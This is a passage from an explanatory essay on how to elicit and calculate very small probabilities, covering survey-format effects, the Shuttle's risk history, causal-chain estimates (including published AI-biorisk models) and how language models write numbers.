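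The reader who offered the bet also wanted to try the 1-in-X format with common events as examples, such as rolling a 5 on a die (1 in 6) or dying in a car accident at some point in life (1 in 100). This would show whether people's answers follow the examples they see. Asking all the groups about a few events with known probabilities would also help, because otherwise the experiment could show that the formats disagree but not which gives better answers.

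### Four ways of asking about the same deaths

An older experiment gives some idea of what a format can do without a list of rare events. Fischhoff and MacGregor (1983), in *Judged Lethality*, asked 158 people how deadly 20 illnesses and other conditions were. Each person answered one of four kinds of question, shown here for influenza:

- *Deaths per 100,000:* for each 100,000 people who have influenza, how many die of it?
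- *Number of deaths:* 80 million people had influenza last year. How many died of it?
- *Survivors per death:* for each person who dies of influenza, how many have it and survive?
- *Number of survivors:* 5,000 people die of influenza in a normal year. How many have it and survive?

Anyone who knows the death rate can answer all four. The researchers converted the answers into deaths per 100,000 people affected and averaged them with geometric means, which limit the influence of a few huge answers.

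| Condition | Deaths per 100,000 | Number of deaths | Survivors per death | Number of survivors | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 10,889 | 10,475 | 160 | 21,749 | 37,500 |
| Heart attack | 13,011 | 3,666 | 131 | 27,477 | 16,250 |
| Diabetes | 487 | 101 | 52 | 5,666 | 800 |
| Asthma | 155 | 12 | 14 | 599 | 33 |
| Influenza | 393 | 6 | 26 | 511 | 6 |

For heart attacks, the highest estimate is 210 times the lowest. For diabetes, people appear to overestimate the danger sevenfold or underestimate it fifteenfold, depending on the question. Yet the four groups ranked the conditions in much the same order, with rank correlations between groups of 0.72 to 0.83 (1 would mean identical orders). All four rankings were also close to the one in the official statistics.

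Asking for survivors per death is nearly the same as using the 1-in-X format, because if 1 in 16,000 patients dies, there are 15,999 survivors for each death. This question produced underestimates for 17 of the 20 conditions. Its median estimate was 0.18 times the actual rate, compared with 1.86 times for deaths per 100,000, roughly a tenfold drop. This suggests that the 1-in-X format explains a small part of the drop in the tournament's survey and that the examples explain much more. The comparison is loose because nobody in the experiment was asked to answer in percentages and the conditions were familiar.

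Survivors per death was also the hardest question. A typical individual answer was wrong by a factor of 33, compared with 10 to 13 for the other three questions. Reluctance to write large numbers can't explain this, because people's answers were too large. Fischhoff and MacGregor considered several explanations and found none that fitted all four groups.

In a second experiment, people were told the correct answers for ten of the conditions, then unexpectedly asked to recall them an hour later. The median error for survivors per death fell from a factor of 10.5 to 2.6, about the same as for the other questions. Someone who does badly in an unfamiliar format may therefore be able to learn it. But people were recalling figures they had been given, so we don't know whether their estimates for new conditions would have improved.

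### Answers that follow the scale

The answers offered can also affect which one people choose. In *Probability, Danger, and Coercion*, Slovic and Monahan (1994) showed 191 people, mostly students, 32 short descriptions of invented psychiatric patients. The students estimated the probability that each patient would harm someone within three years. They also said whether the patient was dangerous and whether to use coercion if the patient refused hospital treatment.

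About half the students chose from eleven probabilities, from 0% to 100% in steps of 10. The rest chose from thirteen options: "less than 1 chance in 1,000", 1 in 1,000, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% to 40% in steps of 5, and "greater than 40%". The researchers then repeated the experiment with 137 clinicians, who judged eight of the patients. These clinicians worked with the courts and had typically been in practice for 12 years.

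| | Scale in steps of 10 | Scale with small probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Students' average probability of harm | 44% | 12% |
| Students' answers of 10% or less | 10.8% | 67.7% |
| Clinicians' average probability of harm | 41% | 19% |
| Clinicians' answers of 10% or less | 20.0% | 49.3% |

The clinicians' average fell by more than half, but they called about a third of the patients dangerous whichever scale they used. Students and clinicians also ranked the patients in nearly the same order on both scales, with correlations of 0.95 and 0.99. Slovic and Monahan concluded that people had treated the options as a rating from 1 to 11 or 1 to 13 and paid little attention to the printed numbers. The students' judgements of danger support this. The typical student began to call patients dangerous at 60% on one scale and 20% on the other, and each of these options is about three-fifths of the way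 up its scale.

The experiment added small options to the scale and removed high ones. A clinician who thought the probability was 70% could only choose "greater than 40%", which the researchers counted as 70%. Both changes therefore contributed to the lower averages.

Buttons had a similar effect in a poll about AI. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, by the research group AI Impacts, describes four small polls of about 570 Americans in total, 500 of them in the main one. Respondents estimated how likely very advanced AI would be to cause human extinction or leave humanity "substantially disempowered", using a text box, a slider, or buttons that showed ranges. The average answer across all formats was 24% and the median was 11%, but people with buttons gave substantially lower answers. Nathan Young, who co-ran the polls, suggested that the buttons for "under 1%" and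 "1–5%" made low answers more noticeable and more socially acceptable.

The respondents then read an argument about AI risk and answered again. In the main poll, 65% gave the same answer, 20% raised it and 15% lowered it. People with a slider changed their answers much more often in both directions, probably because it is hard to hit the same point twice. Someone who compares slider answers before and after a discussion could easily mistake these slips for changes of mind. AI Impacts describes the polls as "small and scrappy" and did not analyse them carefully, so the direction of the button effect is more useful than its size.

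Buttons also require the researcher to decide what number each range stands for. AI Impacts used something like the geometric mean of the two ends, so 5–25% counts as √(5 × 25), or about 11%. This doesn't work for "under 1%", because the geometric mean of 0 and 1 is 0. The researcher has to choose a lower end above zero, and the result depends on that choice. The button counts as 0.1% if the lower end is 0.01%, but as 0.01% if the lower end is 0.0001%. A longer list of buttons could avoid this problem, but a list with fourteen options below 10% and two above 90% would suggest to respondents that sensible people choose low numbers.

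The type of scale doesn't always affect people's answers. Witteman, Renooij and Koele (2007), in *Medicine in words and numbers*, sent Dutch general practitioners descriptions of everyday medical situations with a scale labelled in words, in numbers, or in both. Eighty-six replied, and the type of scale made no significant difference in any of the twelve situations that called for a single probability. The doctors knew such cases well, and their average answers ranged from 14% to 94%. All three scales also ran from impossible to certain, with the labels in matching positions, so someone who chose a point on the line by feel, as Slovic and Monahan's participants seem to have done, would have chosen much the same point on each.

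### Would experts' answers shift as much?

In the discussion under the tournament announcement, commenters argued that if a different format could turn the public's 2% into 1 in 30 million, the AI experts' 3% might also depend on the percentage format. An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, said the size of the effect had surprised the team but thought the format had probably affected tournament participants less, because most of the experts already had views on the subject and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities.

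The reader who had raised the problem agreed that both groups would shift less than the public, but pointed out that a shift much smaller than the public's six orders of magnitude could still be large. Suppose a new format lowered the superforecasters' estimate by three orders of magnitude and the experts' by four. The superforecasters' 0.38% for AI extinction would become about 1 in 260,000, and the experts' 3% would become about 1 in 330,000. The risk would then look tiny, and the experts would no longer be the more worried group.

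The tournament's results give the employee some support. Both groups gave probabilities far below 1% for natural causes, where they had a geological record to work from, but they had no such record for AI.

The studies of clinicians suggest that professional experience reduces the effect of the response scale but does not remove it. The scale with small probabilities lowered the students' average by a factor of 3.7 and the clinicians' by a factor of 2.2. Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000), in *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication*, then gave clinicians summaries of real cases, and the effect remained. It also remained when clinicians were taught how to make such judgements and when they estimated frequencies instead of probabilities. The frequency scales lowered the average answer further, although Slovic and colleagues found that clinicians considered a patient more of a risk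 at "10 out of 100" than at "10%".

Clinicians who assess violence aren't trained forecasters, and their scales covered only three orders of magnitude, so we can't infer from their results how far an AI expert's answer would shift. In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Karger said that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains". The employee who replied to the reader said the institute was already working on the problem. For now, it would be wise to treat an expert's 3% as an answer to a question asked in percentages, and to ask in another format before relying on it.

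### Enlarging the bottom of the scale

In 2000, Steven Woloshin and colleagues tested a scale designed to give small probabilities more room without making people work with large numbers. Their *magnifier scale* is an ordinary line from 0% to 100% with a drawing of a magnifying glass over the bottom end. The glass shows the range from 0% to 1% on a logarithmic scale.

The researchers asked 100 veterans and family members and 107 university staff and students to judge the probability of six events on the magnifier scale, on two ordinary lines and in the 1-in-X format. The participants also ranked the events directly and repeated the task about two weeks later. On the magnifier scale, the order of their answers correlated 0.72 with their direct rankings, and their answers correlated 0.55 with those they gave two weeks later. Only 2% of the responses were missing or invalid. The ordinary lines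 did about as well, but the 1-in-X format did worse on every measure.

The magnifier gave people more room at the low end of the scale. The median estimate for the chance of having sextuplets was about 1 in 100 on the ordinary line and about 1 in 100,000 with the magnifier. If 1 in 100 were right, most people would know a family with sextuplets, so the lower answer is clearly closer to the truth.

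Woloshin and colleagues found that the magnifier scale left estimates for common events unchanged, but *Comparing the Standard Rating Scale and the Magnifier Scale* (Gurmankin, Helweg-Larsen and colleagues, 2005) reports that it lowered them. Among 463 students, the magnifier lowered estimates for events both below and above 1%. It also lowered estimates for common events among another 105 students and among 222 patients with high blood pressure, who judged their own chances of a heart attack and a stroke. People may have taken the enlarged section as a sign that low answers were expected, as they seem to have done with the buttons. When the researchers gave students numerical information about the risks, the two scales produced the same answers. The format apparently matters most to people who have little other information, and anyone estimating the chance of human extinction is in that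 position.

*An example of magnifying effect on a risk scale*, from the European drug-safety project IMI PROTECT, describes another drawback of the magnifier. The main line is linear but the enlarged part is logarithmic, so equal distances mean different things in the two parts and people may misread them.

A follow-up question can also let people report very small probabilities, without showing everyone the enlarged section. In *Assessing small nonzero perceptions of chance*, Bruine de Bruin, Parker and Maurer (2011) asked people for their chance of catching H1N1 influenza (swine flu) and their chance of dying from it if they did. People first marked a line from 0% to 100%. Those who answered between 0% and 1% then received a second question with more options in that range. Fewer people gave 0% as their final answer, and the revised answers better predicted their attitudes and what they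 said they did about the flu. Some of the original zeros were therefore small probabilities that people had rounded down, while others came from people who did feel safe.

Since people who answer above 1% never see the extra options, the follow-up can't lower their estimates for common events. But it also misses anyone whose first answer is too high. Members of the public in the tournament gave medians of 5% and 2%, so more than half of them would not have seen a follow-up shown only for answers up to 1%. For questions about extinction, it would be better to show the follow-up to everyone who answers 10% or less.

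### Why lotteries and imagined patients failed for a rare cancer

In *How to Elicit Many Probabilities*, van der Gaag, Renooij and colleagues (1999) tried two methods that don't use scales. They were building a computer model to help doctors choose treatments for cancer of the oesophagus. The model needed almost 3,000 probabilities, which neither patient records nor published research could supply, so they asked two oncologists for them.

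In one method, the interviewer asks the expert to imagine choosing between two lotteries. For example, the expert could win a prize if the patient's cancer has spread, or win the same prize with a known chance of 20%. The interviewer adjusts the known chance until the expert has no preference, and takes that chance as the expert's probability. The oncologists found many of these lotteries hard to imagine because they involved rare or unethical situations. The method was also far too slow for thousands of questions.

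The frequency method required the oncologists to picture 100 patients whose tumours had certain characteristics and say how many would have another. This cancer is uncommon in the Netherlands, and the hospital treated only about a hundred cases a year, so a doctor there might see very few patients with a particular combination of characteristics. The oncologists found it difficult or impossible to picture a hundred of them. The format makes sense when people know of many similar cases. If an event has never happened, people have to imagine the cases before they can count them.

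A plain line marked 0, 0.5 and 1 didn't work well either. The oncologists had little to guide them, and when they marked several probabilities on one line, they tended to space the marks attractively. They much preferred a scale that combined numbers and words, and gave 150 to 200 probabilities an hour with it. But the words worked badly for small probabilities. The researchers had placed "improbable" at about 15%, while the oncologists took it to mean 5% or less, because doctors in their field avoid telling patients that anything is impossible.

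### Choosing comparison events

Slovic and Monahan suggested asking clinicians to place a patient on a scale marked with events of known probability. This draws on a strength, since people kept the risks in the same order in nearly every study here, even when their numbers differed greatly. But the events may act as anchors. In the AI Impacts polls, the argument that was least effective at raising people's estimates included the claim that experts put substantial weight on extinction, "e.g. 5%". A reader suggested that people whose first answer was above 5% had moved towards that figure.

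The interviewer can't remove this influence but can spread it evenly by using one comparison event for every power of ten. Combination locks with ten digits on each dial are convenient for this, because a single random try has a 1 in 100 chance of opening a lock with two dials, a 1 in 1,000 chance with three dials, and so on. These probabilities are exact, and the events don't involve death. Lightning and plane crashes are more vivid, but people already fear them and often misjudge how common they are. Using locks is a proposal, so an interviewer should test them on events with known probabilities before relying on them.

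### A worked interview

Stan Pinsent, the reader who wanted forecasters to see the ratios between their answers, also suggested asking for the order of magnitude first and narrowing it down afterwards. Suppose an interviewer does this with an engineer who has to estimate the chance that a particular dam will fail before the end of 2036 and kill at least 100 people. The interviewer uses locks with one to seven dials and a separate box for "impossible".

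The interviewer asks whether the disaster is more or less likely than opening a lock with four dials on one random try. The engineer says it is more likely. Asked next about two dials and then three, the engineer says it is less likely both times, so the answer lies between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. Seven locks divide the scale into eight ranges. If the interviewer starts with the middle lock and halves the remaining ranges with each question, three questions are always enough. With several experts, it is better to start some at two dials and others at six, even if this takes an extra question, to see whether the starting point affects the results.

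To narrow the range, the interviewer allows more than one try at the four-dial lock. Three different tries give a chance of 3 in 10,000, or 0.03%, which is close to the middle of the range on a logarithmic scale. The engineer thinks the disaster is less likely than that, but can't say whether it is more or less likely than opening the lock in two tries, or 0.02%. The interviewer stops there because further questions would only add digits, and writes down "about 0.02%, between 0.01% and 0.03%".

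The flu study by Bruine de Bruin and colleagues supports asking a second, finer question, but its participants first gave a percentage. Pinsent suggested that the organisers explore the order-of-magnitude question, but gave no experimental evidence that it makes estimates more accurate.

After an hour on other subjects, the interviewer asks the question again as a frequency: "Imagine 100,000 dams like this one over the same period. How many would fail and kill at least 100 people?" The group is this large so that the engineer's earlier estimate of 0.02% corresponds to 20 dams rather than a fraction of one. The engineer answers 100, or 0.1%, which is five times the earlier estimate.

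The interviewer shows the engineer both figures and asks why they differ. For the higher figure, the engineer had pictured dams of the same design all over the world, many of them badly maintained, whereas this one passed inspection last year. The inspection is a good reason to prefer the lower figure, 0.02%, but the engineer now thinks they gave it too much weight and settles on 0.03%. If the engineer had found no reason for the difference, the interviewer should have reported a range from 0.02% to 0.1%.

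Fischhoff and MacGregor, like Slovic and Monahan, gave different formats to different people. Their results are a good reason to ask each person in two formats, but they don't show that someone who reconciles two answers will end up nearer the truth. If the engineer had answered exactly 20, the interviewer should also have asked how they got that number, because multiplying a remembered 0.02% by 100,000 checks only the arithmetic.

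## Calculating a small probability from frequencies and causal chains

The dam engineer gave 0.02% and then 0.1% for the same disaster within about an hour. People don't have this trouble with a lottery, because they can calculate the chance of winning without any intuition for such small numbers. If a draw has 14 million equally likely results, a ticket has a 1 in 14 million chance of winning.

Few dangers have known odds, but calculation is still worth trying when someone has counted comparable cases, or when the event can only happen through a series of steps that people can judge one at a time. Otherwise, the interviewer has to ask for the number directly. Even a calculation depends on someone's judgement about which cases are comparable and which steps to include, and errors in that judgement can also make the result wrong by a factor of 100.

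### Base rates with few or no events

The *base rate* of an event is how often events of the same kind have happened. When there have been a few dozen, one can estimate the probability by dividing their number by the number of trials. It is harder when there have been none, as with the early Space Shuttle, which flew 24 times without a loss before Challenger broke up on the 25th flight, in January 1986.

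At the time of the Challenger accident, NASA's working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, and management put it at 1 in 100,000. The physicist Richard Feynman reported these estimates in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official accident report.

The 24 safe flights could not settle the matter. If the chance of a loss is p on every flight, the chance of n flights without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, we look for the value that would produce such a record only 5% of the time:

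(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n when n is large.

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*, and 3/n is the 95% upper limit. For 24 flights the limit is 12.5% (the exact solution is 11.7%). The flight record was therefore compatible with a risk as high as about 1 in 9, while management was using 1 in 100,000.

Feynman pointed out that if the chance of losing a Shuttle were 1 in 100,000 per flight, NASA could launch one every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. Bringing the upper limit on that chance down to 1 in 100,000 would take 300,000 flights without a loss, or more than 800 years of daily launches.

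An upper limit isn't a best estimate, and for that we need some belief to start from. A simple Bayesian method expresses the belief as a number of losses, a, in a number of imaginary flights, m. After k losses in n real flights, the estimate is

(a + k) / (m + n).

| Starting belief | Before the first flight | After 24 safe flights | After the loss on the 25th |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 loss in 2 imaginary flights | 1 in 2 | 1 in 26 | 1 in 14 |
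| 1 loss in 25 | 1 in 25 | 1 in 49 | 1 in 25 |
| 1 loss in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,024 | 1 in 50,000 |
| 0.001 losses in 100 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 124,000 | 1 in 125 |

The first row is the traditional choice for someone who claims to know nothing, but a poor one for rare events because it starts at 50%. The last two rows both start at 1 in 100,000. After one accident, an expert who holds that estimate as firmly as if they had watched 100,000 flights will hardly change it, while one who holds it loosely will move to 1 in 125. An interviewer who records only "1 in 100,000" can't tell these two experts apart, but could by also asking what they would say after one accident.

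The estimate in the second row comes from the failure rate of other rockets. NASA's range safety officer found 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for mature designs, then doubled that probability because each Shuttle had two such rockets. NASA officials objected that those rockets carried no crew, and that for a crewed vehicle the chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether this meant that the chance was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

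Near misses are also evidence. Hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the Shuttle's booster rockets on several flights before one failed on Challenger, but officials took each safe return as a sign that erosion was acceptable. For the main engines, Feynman instead counted the serious failures. There had been about 16 in 250,000 seconds of running, 13 in the first half of that time and three in the second. He guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one more surprise. An engine runs for about 500 seconds per mission, so his guess implies at least one surprise per engine every 500 missions. NASA management estimated the probability of engine failure at 1 in 100,000.

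Adding similar cases gives more trials. If 1,000 dams of similar design have stood for 20 years without a disaster, that is 20,000 dam-years, and the upper limit is 0.015% a year. But the engineer had already rejected some of the world's dams as too badly maintained to compare, and every such exclusion raises the limit.

We can even treat humanity's survival as a record of years without extinction. Our species has lasted at least 200,000 years, so the rule of three puts the yearly chance of natural extinction below about 1 in 67,000. But only a surviving species can do this calculation, so it will always find no extinction in its record, however dangerous its past was. The record is also almost no help in estimating the risk from dangers that are only a few decades old, such as engineered viruses and AI.

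### Measuring rare outputs of a language model

Researchers can't fly the Shuttle 300,000 times, but they can run a language model as often as they can afford, and *importance sampling* reduces the number of runs they need to estimate a small probability. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates the method on a small model that writes children's stories. Suppose such a model mentions a xylophone in 1 story out of 10,000. A sample of 500 stories will probably contain no xylophones. If researchers instead sample 500 stories from an altered version that mentions xylophones in 1 story out of 10, they will find about 50. If the altered version is 1,000 times more likely than the original to produce each of those 50 stories, each counts as 0.001 of a story. The weighted total is 0.05, and dividing it by 500 gives the original probability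 of 1 in 10,000.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, matched the results of brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, report that importance sampling often returns zero for outputs with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, because it never finds an input that triggers them.

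### Multiplying the steps

The engineer may have no useful record of disasters at similar dams, but can say what would have to happen first. Suppose a flood could exceed what the spillway can carry. The engineer gives a 10% chance of such a flood before the end of 2036, a 5% chance that it would break the dam, and a 2% chance that the break would kill at least 100 people, since the valley has a good warning system. The chance of all three is

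10% × 5% × 2% = 0.01%.

The engineer never had to judge a number below 2%. This helps a lot if people make the random errors that Costello and Watts describe. The 1% error rate that turned 0.01% into about 1.01% would turn 10%, 5% and 2% into 10.8%, 5.9% and 3.0%. These multiply to 0.019%, which is less than twice the correct answer.

The multiplication is only valid if each probability assumes that the earlier steps have already happened:

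P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B, given A) × P(C, given A and B).

The engineer's 2% was for a valley with working phones and open roads. A flood big enough to break the dam might cut both, and the chance of 100 deaths might then be 20%, which would raise the result to 0.1%, ten times the first answer. The interviewer should therefore describe what has already gone wrong before asking about the next step. If the three probabilities didn't assume that the earlier steps had happened, they would show only that the answer is between zero and 2%.

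Errors in the steps also multiply. If the engineer's estimate of every probability is twice the true value, the product is eight times too high for a chain of three steps and 64 times too high for six. Errors that are as likely to be high as low partly cancel. If the typical error in each step is then a factor of two, the typical error in the product is a factor of about 3 for three steps and 5.5 for six.

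Splitting an event into more steps can also make the estimate too low. Ten steps that each have a true probability of 98% give 82% together, but an expert who is reluctant to go above 80% and assigns that to every step will arrive at 11%. It's best to stop dividing when the new steps would be no easier to judge than the one they came from.

It isn't clear who should estimate each step. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a procedure in which subject-matter experts make the estimates after some practice exercises, and superforecasters question their reasoning. Such experts are scarce, but according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, nobody yet knows whether superforecasters could usefully estimate a single step themselves, such as how much an AI model's skill would help at one stage of a cyberattack.

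### Routes that the calculation leaves out

The engineer's 0.01% covers only floods. Water could also seep through the foundations and wash them away. If that route has a probability of 0.02%, the total is about 0.03%. Listing routes can raise people's estimates for psychological reasons, as unpacking does, but an estimate that omits a real route is too low even if people judge each step in the chain carefully.

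NASA later found out how much its early calculations had missed. Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, used the Shuttle's current risk model, which drew on 30 years of flights, to calculate the risk at earlier dates. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014), in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, report that the risk for the first flight was 1 in 12 by this method. A longer version of their paper lists predictions that analysts had made over the years.

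| Estimate | How analysts made it | Chance of losing the crew on a flight |
|---|---|---|
| 1982 | Engineering judgement | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| 1983 | The same approach, with more use of failure data | 1 in 35 |
| 1995 | Model of some of the Shuttle's systems | 1 in 131 |
| 1998 | Similar model, unpublished | 1 in 234 |
| 2003–2010 | Full model, after the loss of Columbia | 1 in 61 to 1 in 90 |
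| First flight (1981), in hindsight | Full model with the original design | 1 in 12 |

The rows from 1995 on describe a Shuttle that NASA had made safer after Challenger, so they aren't directly comparable with the first two. Still, the 1983 analysts came much closer than the 1982 analysts by relying more on failure data.

A story on the website collectSPACE about an internal NASA study puts the risk even higher, at 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16. If those figures are right, the Shuttle had only about a 7% chance of completing its first 24 flights safely, and the engineers who said 1 in 100 also underestimated the risk, by a factor of about ten.

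These figures rely on hindsight, and a model built after an accident will naturally give that accident a high probability. The flight record can't confirm them. A run of 24 successes followed by a loss is about 790 times as likely if the risk per flight is 1 in 100 as if it is 1 in 100,000, so Challenger was strong evidence against management's figure. But the same run is only 1.3 times as likely at 1 in 12 as at 1 in 100, so it is weak evidence for choosing between those two.

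Benjamin and colleagues estimate that the real risk before the shuttle's 25th flight was about five times what a detailed analysis would have shown at the time. Most of the difference came from the kinds of failure that destroyed Challenger and Columbia. Engineers already knew that the seals could fail in the cold and that loose foam could damage the vehicle, but greatly underestimated both dangers.

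Nuclear power has a similar history. The Reactor Safety Study of the 1970s, the first full analysis of this kind, calculated a 1 in 20,000 chance per year that a reactor's core would melt. Benjamin and colleagues count three core melts in about 15,000 years of combined commercial reactor operation worldwide up to 2014, or one per 5,000 years. They think only Fukushima followed a route to meltdown that the analysts had known about. The accident at Three Mile Island developed largely because the control room had inadequate instruments, and Chernobyl began with operators' mistakes of a kind that risk models didn't include. Counting only Fukushima gives one melt in 15,000 years, so the study was about right for the routes it covered, as far as one event can show.

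The gap between real and known risk seems to depend on how new a technology is and how fast people build it. For early rockets, Benjamin and colleagues put the ratio of real to known risk at about 10 for the Soviet Soyuz family, which engineers built under extreme time pressure, and about 3 for the American Atlas. The ratio was close to 1 for Delta, which reused parts of an older rocket whose faults were already known. Benjamin and colleagues recommend adding a margin for unknown routes to failure before comparing a calculated risk with a safety limit.

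### Two estimates of AI and engineered epidemics

Researchers have estimated how AI might change the risk of an engineered epidemic both by asking people for probabilities and by calculating them. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading forecasters for the probability of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. Participants then gave new probabilities on the assumption that AI had reached particular levels of skill.

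The median expert forecast started at 0.3% and rose to 1.5% assuming AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* also describes a scenario in which AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The median forecast in that scenario was 1.25%, falling to 0.4% if AI companies added safeguards and the law required suppliers of genetic material to screen their customers and orders.

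In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Righetti (2025) calculated the probability of a different event, a deliberate attack by one person or a very small group that causes an epidemic with at least 10,000 deaths. The model multiplies the probabilities of the steps separately for three groups of people. Where the table gives two figures, the second assumes that AI can coach people through the laboratory work and help them plan an attack.

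| | Laboratory biologists with PhDs | Other science and engineering graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with enough money | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make a known virus in a laboratory | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Would also overcome the practical obstacles | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try in a given year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
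| The release would start an epidemic | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Product: yearly chance of an epidemic | 0.12% → 0.24% | 0.03% → 0.69% | 0.01% → 0.21% |

These rounded figures add up to 0.16% and 1.1%. Righetti's own results, 0.15% and 1.0%, come from 100,000 simulations. Each simulation draws a value for every factor from the range Righetti considered plausible and multiplies them. Ninety percent of the results were between 0.02% and 1.4% without AI assistance, and between 0.15% and 13% with it. Each range spans nearly two orders of magnitude.

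A sixth factor, the number of deaths if an epidemic starts, comes from records of natural pandemics. With this factor included, Righetti estimates that AI increases expected deaths by 12,000 a year, valued at about $100 billion. OpenAI uses $100 billion of damage as a threshold for "severe harm".

The model also allows for dependence between steps. Righetti assumed that people would be more willing to try if they thought AI made success more likely, and doubled the willingness factor for everyone without a PhD in laboratory biology. Without that doubling, the result with AI would have been about 0.7% instead of 1.1%.

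Some of the inputs are much better supported than others. The number of people comes from education and wealth statistics. For the practical obstacles, Righetti compared several records, including a database in which 10 of 48 individuals who sought biological weapons obtained them. The 20% chance of an epidemic after a release relies heavily on private conversations with experts.

The proportion of people who would try is the weakest estimate in the chain, because it is itself a tiny probability. Righetti found about two comparable cases in 200 million person-years, which gives 0.01 per million for science and engineering graduates. A comparison with plots to assassinate American presidents gave about 0.1. The model uses 0.03, roughly halfway between them on a logarithmic scale. Righetti acknowledges that it is hard to tell a 1 in 1,000 risk from a 1 in 10,000 risk here, and thinks public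 records may miss many attempts. The chain therefore still requires judging a very small number, but it makes clear which number to argue about.

AI multiplies the risk by five in the survey and by seven in the model, but the two studies shouldn't be treated as confirming each other, because they define the event differently and aren't independent. Righetti helped run the survey and used its answers as evidence for several of the model's factors. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the model gave median estimates of 0.1% and 0.6% respectively, but they had Righetti's figures to start from.

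A later survey raises doubts about estimates that depend on an assumption. Most experts in the first survey expected AI to match the virologists on the test after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. If the forecasts they made assuming this would happen were a good guide, later forecasts should have been near 1.5%. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues then asked 77 superforecasters and experts about a similar outbreak in 2028, and the median was still 0.3%. The comparison isn't clean, because the participants were different and the question also counted outbreaks that caused $1 trillion of damage. The middle half of the answers ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200.

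The same forecasters then learned the results of a trial in which novices attempted laboratory tasks. Of the novices with mid-2025 AI models, 5.2% completed the three main tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The forecasters had expected AI to help a great deal, but their median risk estimate fell only to 0.2%. When asked to imagine a later trial in which 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without it, they gave a median of 0.7%. In their view, a fivefold increase in laboratory success would roughly double the risk, which fits the idea that laboratory skill is only one of several steps.

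### When the argument itself may be wrong

A margin of five or ten for missing routes may be enough for a risk of 1 in 100. It is much too small for a calculated risk of one in a billion, because a mistake in the theory or the arithmetic can then matter far more than the danger the calculation describes. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg published a formula for this in 2010. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, then

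P(X) = P(X, given A) × P(A) + P(X, given not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a calculation gives one in a billion, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument behind it is wrong, and the risk is 1 in 1,000 if it is wrong. Then

P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001,

or about one in a million. This is a thousand times the calculated risk, and nearly all of it comes from the second term. Refining the calculation until it gives one in a trillion would leave the total at one in a million. Having other people check the argument would help more, if it made an error less likely.

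The correction hardly matters at larger probabilities. If the calculation gives 1% and the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the total is between 0.999% and about 1.1%, depending on whether the disaster's probability given a flawed argument is 0 or 1 or somewhere in between.

By the formula, a NASA manager who believed the figure of 1 in 100,000 but allowed a 10% chance that the engineers' figure of 1 in 100 was right should have reported about 1 in 1,000.

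The hardest number to estimate is the risk if the argument is wrong. If a proof of safety is flawed, we are left with the probability of disaster we would have assigned without it, which may itself be very small. If that probability is one in a million instead of 1 in 1,000, the total in the first example falls to two in a billion. The same difficulty applies to the suggested limit of 10⁻¹⁵ a year for particle accelerators. If the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the yearly risk without it would already have to be below 10⁻¹² to meet that limit, and no calculation within the argument can establish that.

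## Getting small probabilities from language models

Someone still has to judge how likely a disaster would be if the argument for safety were wrong, and researchers can now ask language models as well as experts. A model can answer the same question hundreds of times in many formats, and in a new conversation it has no memory of its earlier answers. A probability that a model writes in its answer is called *verbalized confidence*. How a model writes numbers affects which probabilities it is likely to give.

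### How a model writes a number

A language model writes text one *token* at a time. A token is a short piece of text, such as a word, a punctuation mark, a digit or a common number. At each step, the model calculates a probability for every token that could come next. The software then picks the most probable token or draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities. It adds that token to the text, and the model repeats the calculation.

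Suppose a model has written "The probability is" and now has to begin a number. Using invented figures, say it gives 40% to "1", 30% to "0", 15% to "5" and the rest to other tokens. To write 0.01%, it has to produce "0", a decimal point, "0" and "1". If the decimal point always follows the first zero, and the last two digits have probabilities of 15% and 60%, the chance of getting that far is

30% × 15% × 60% = 2.7%.

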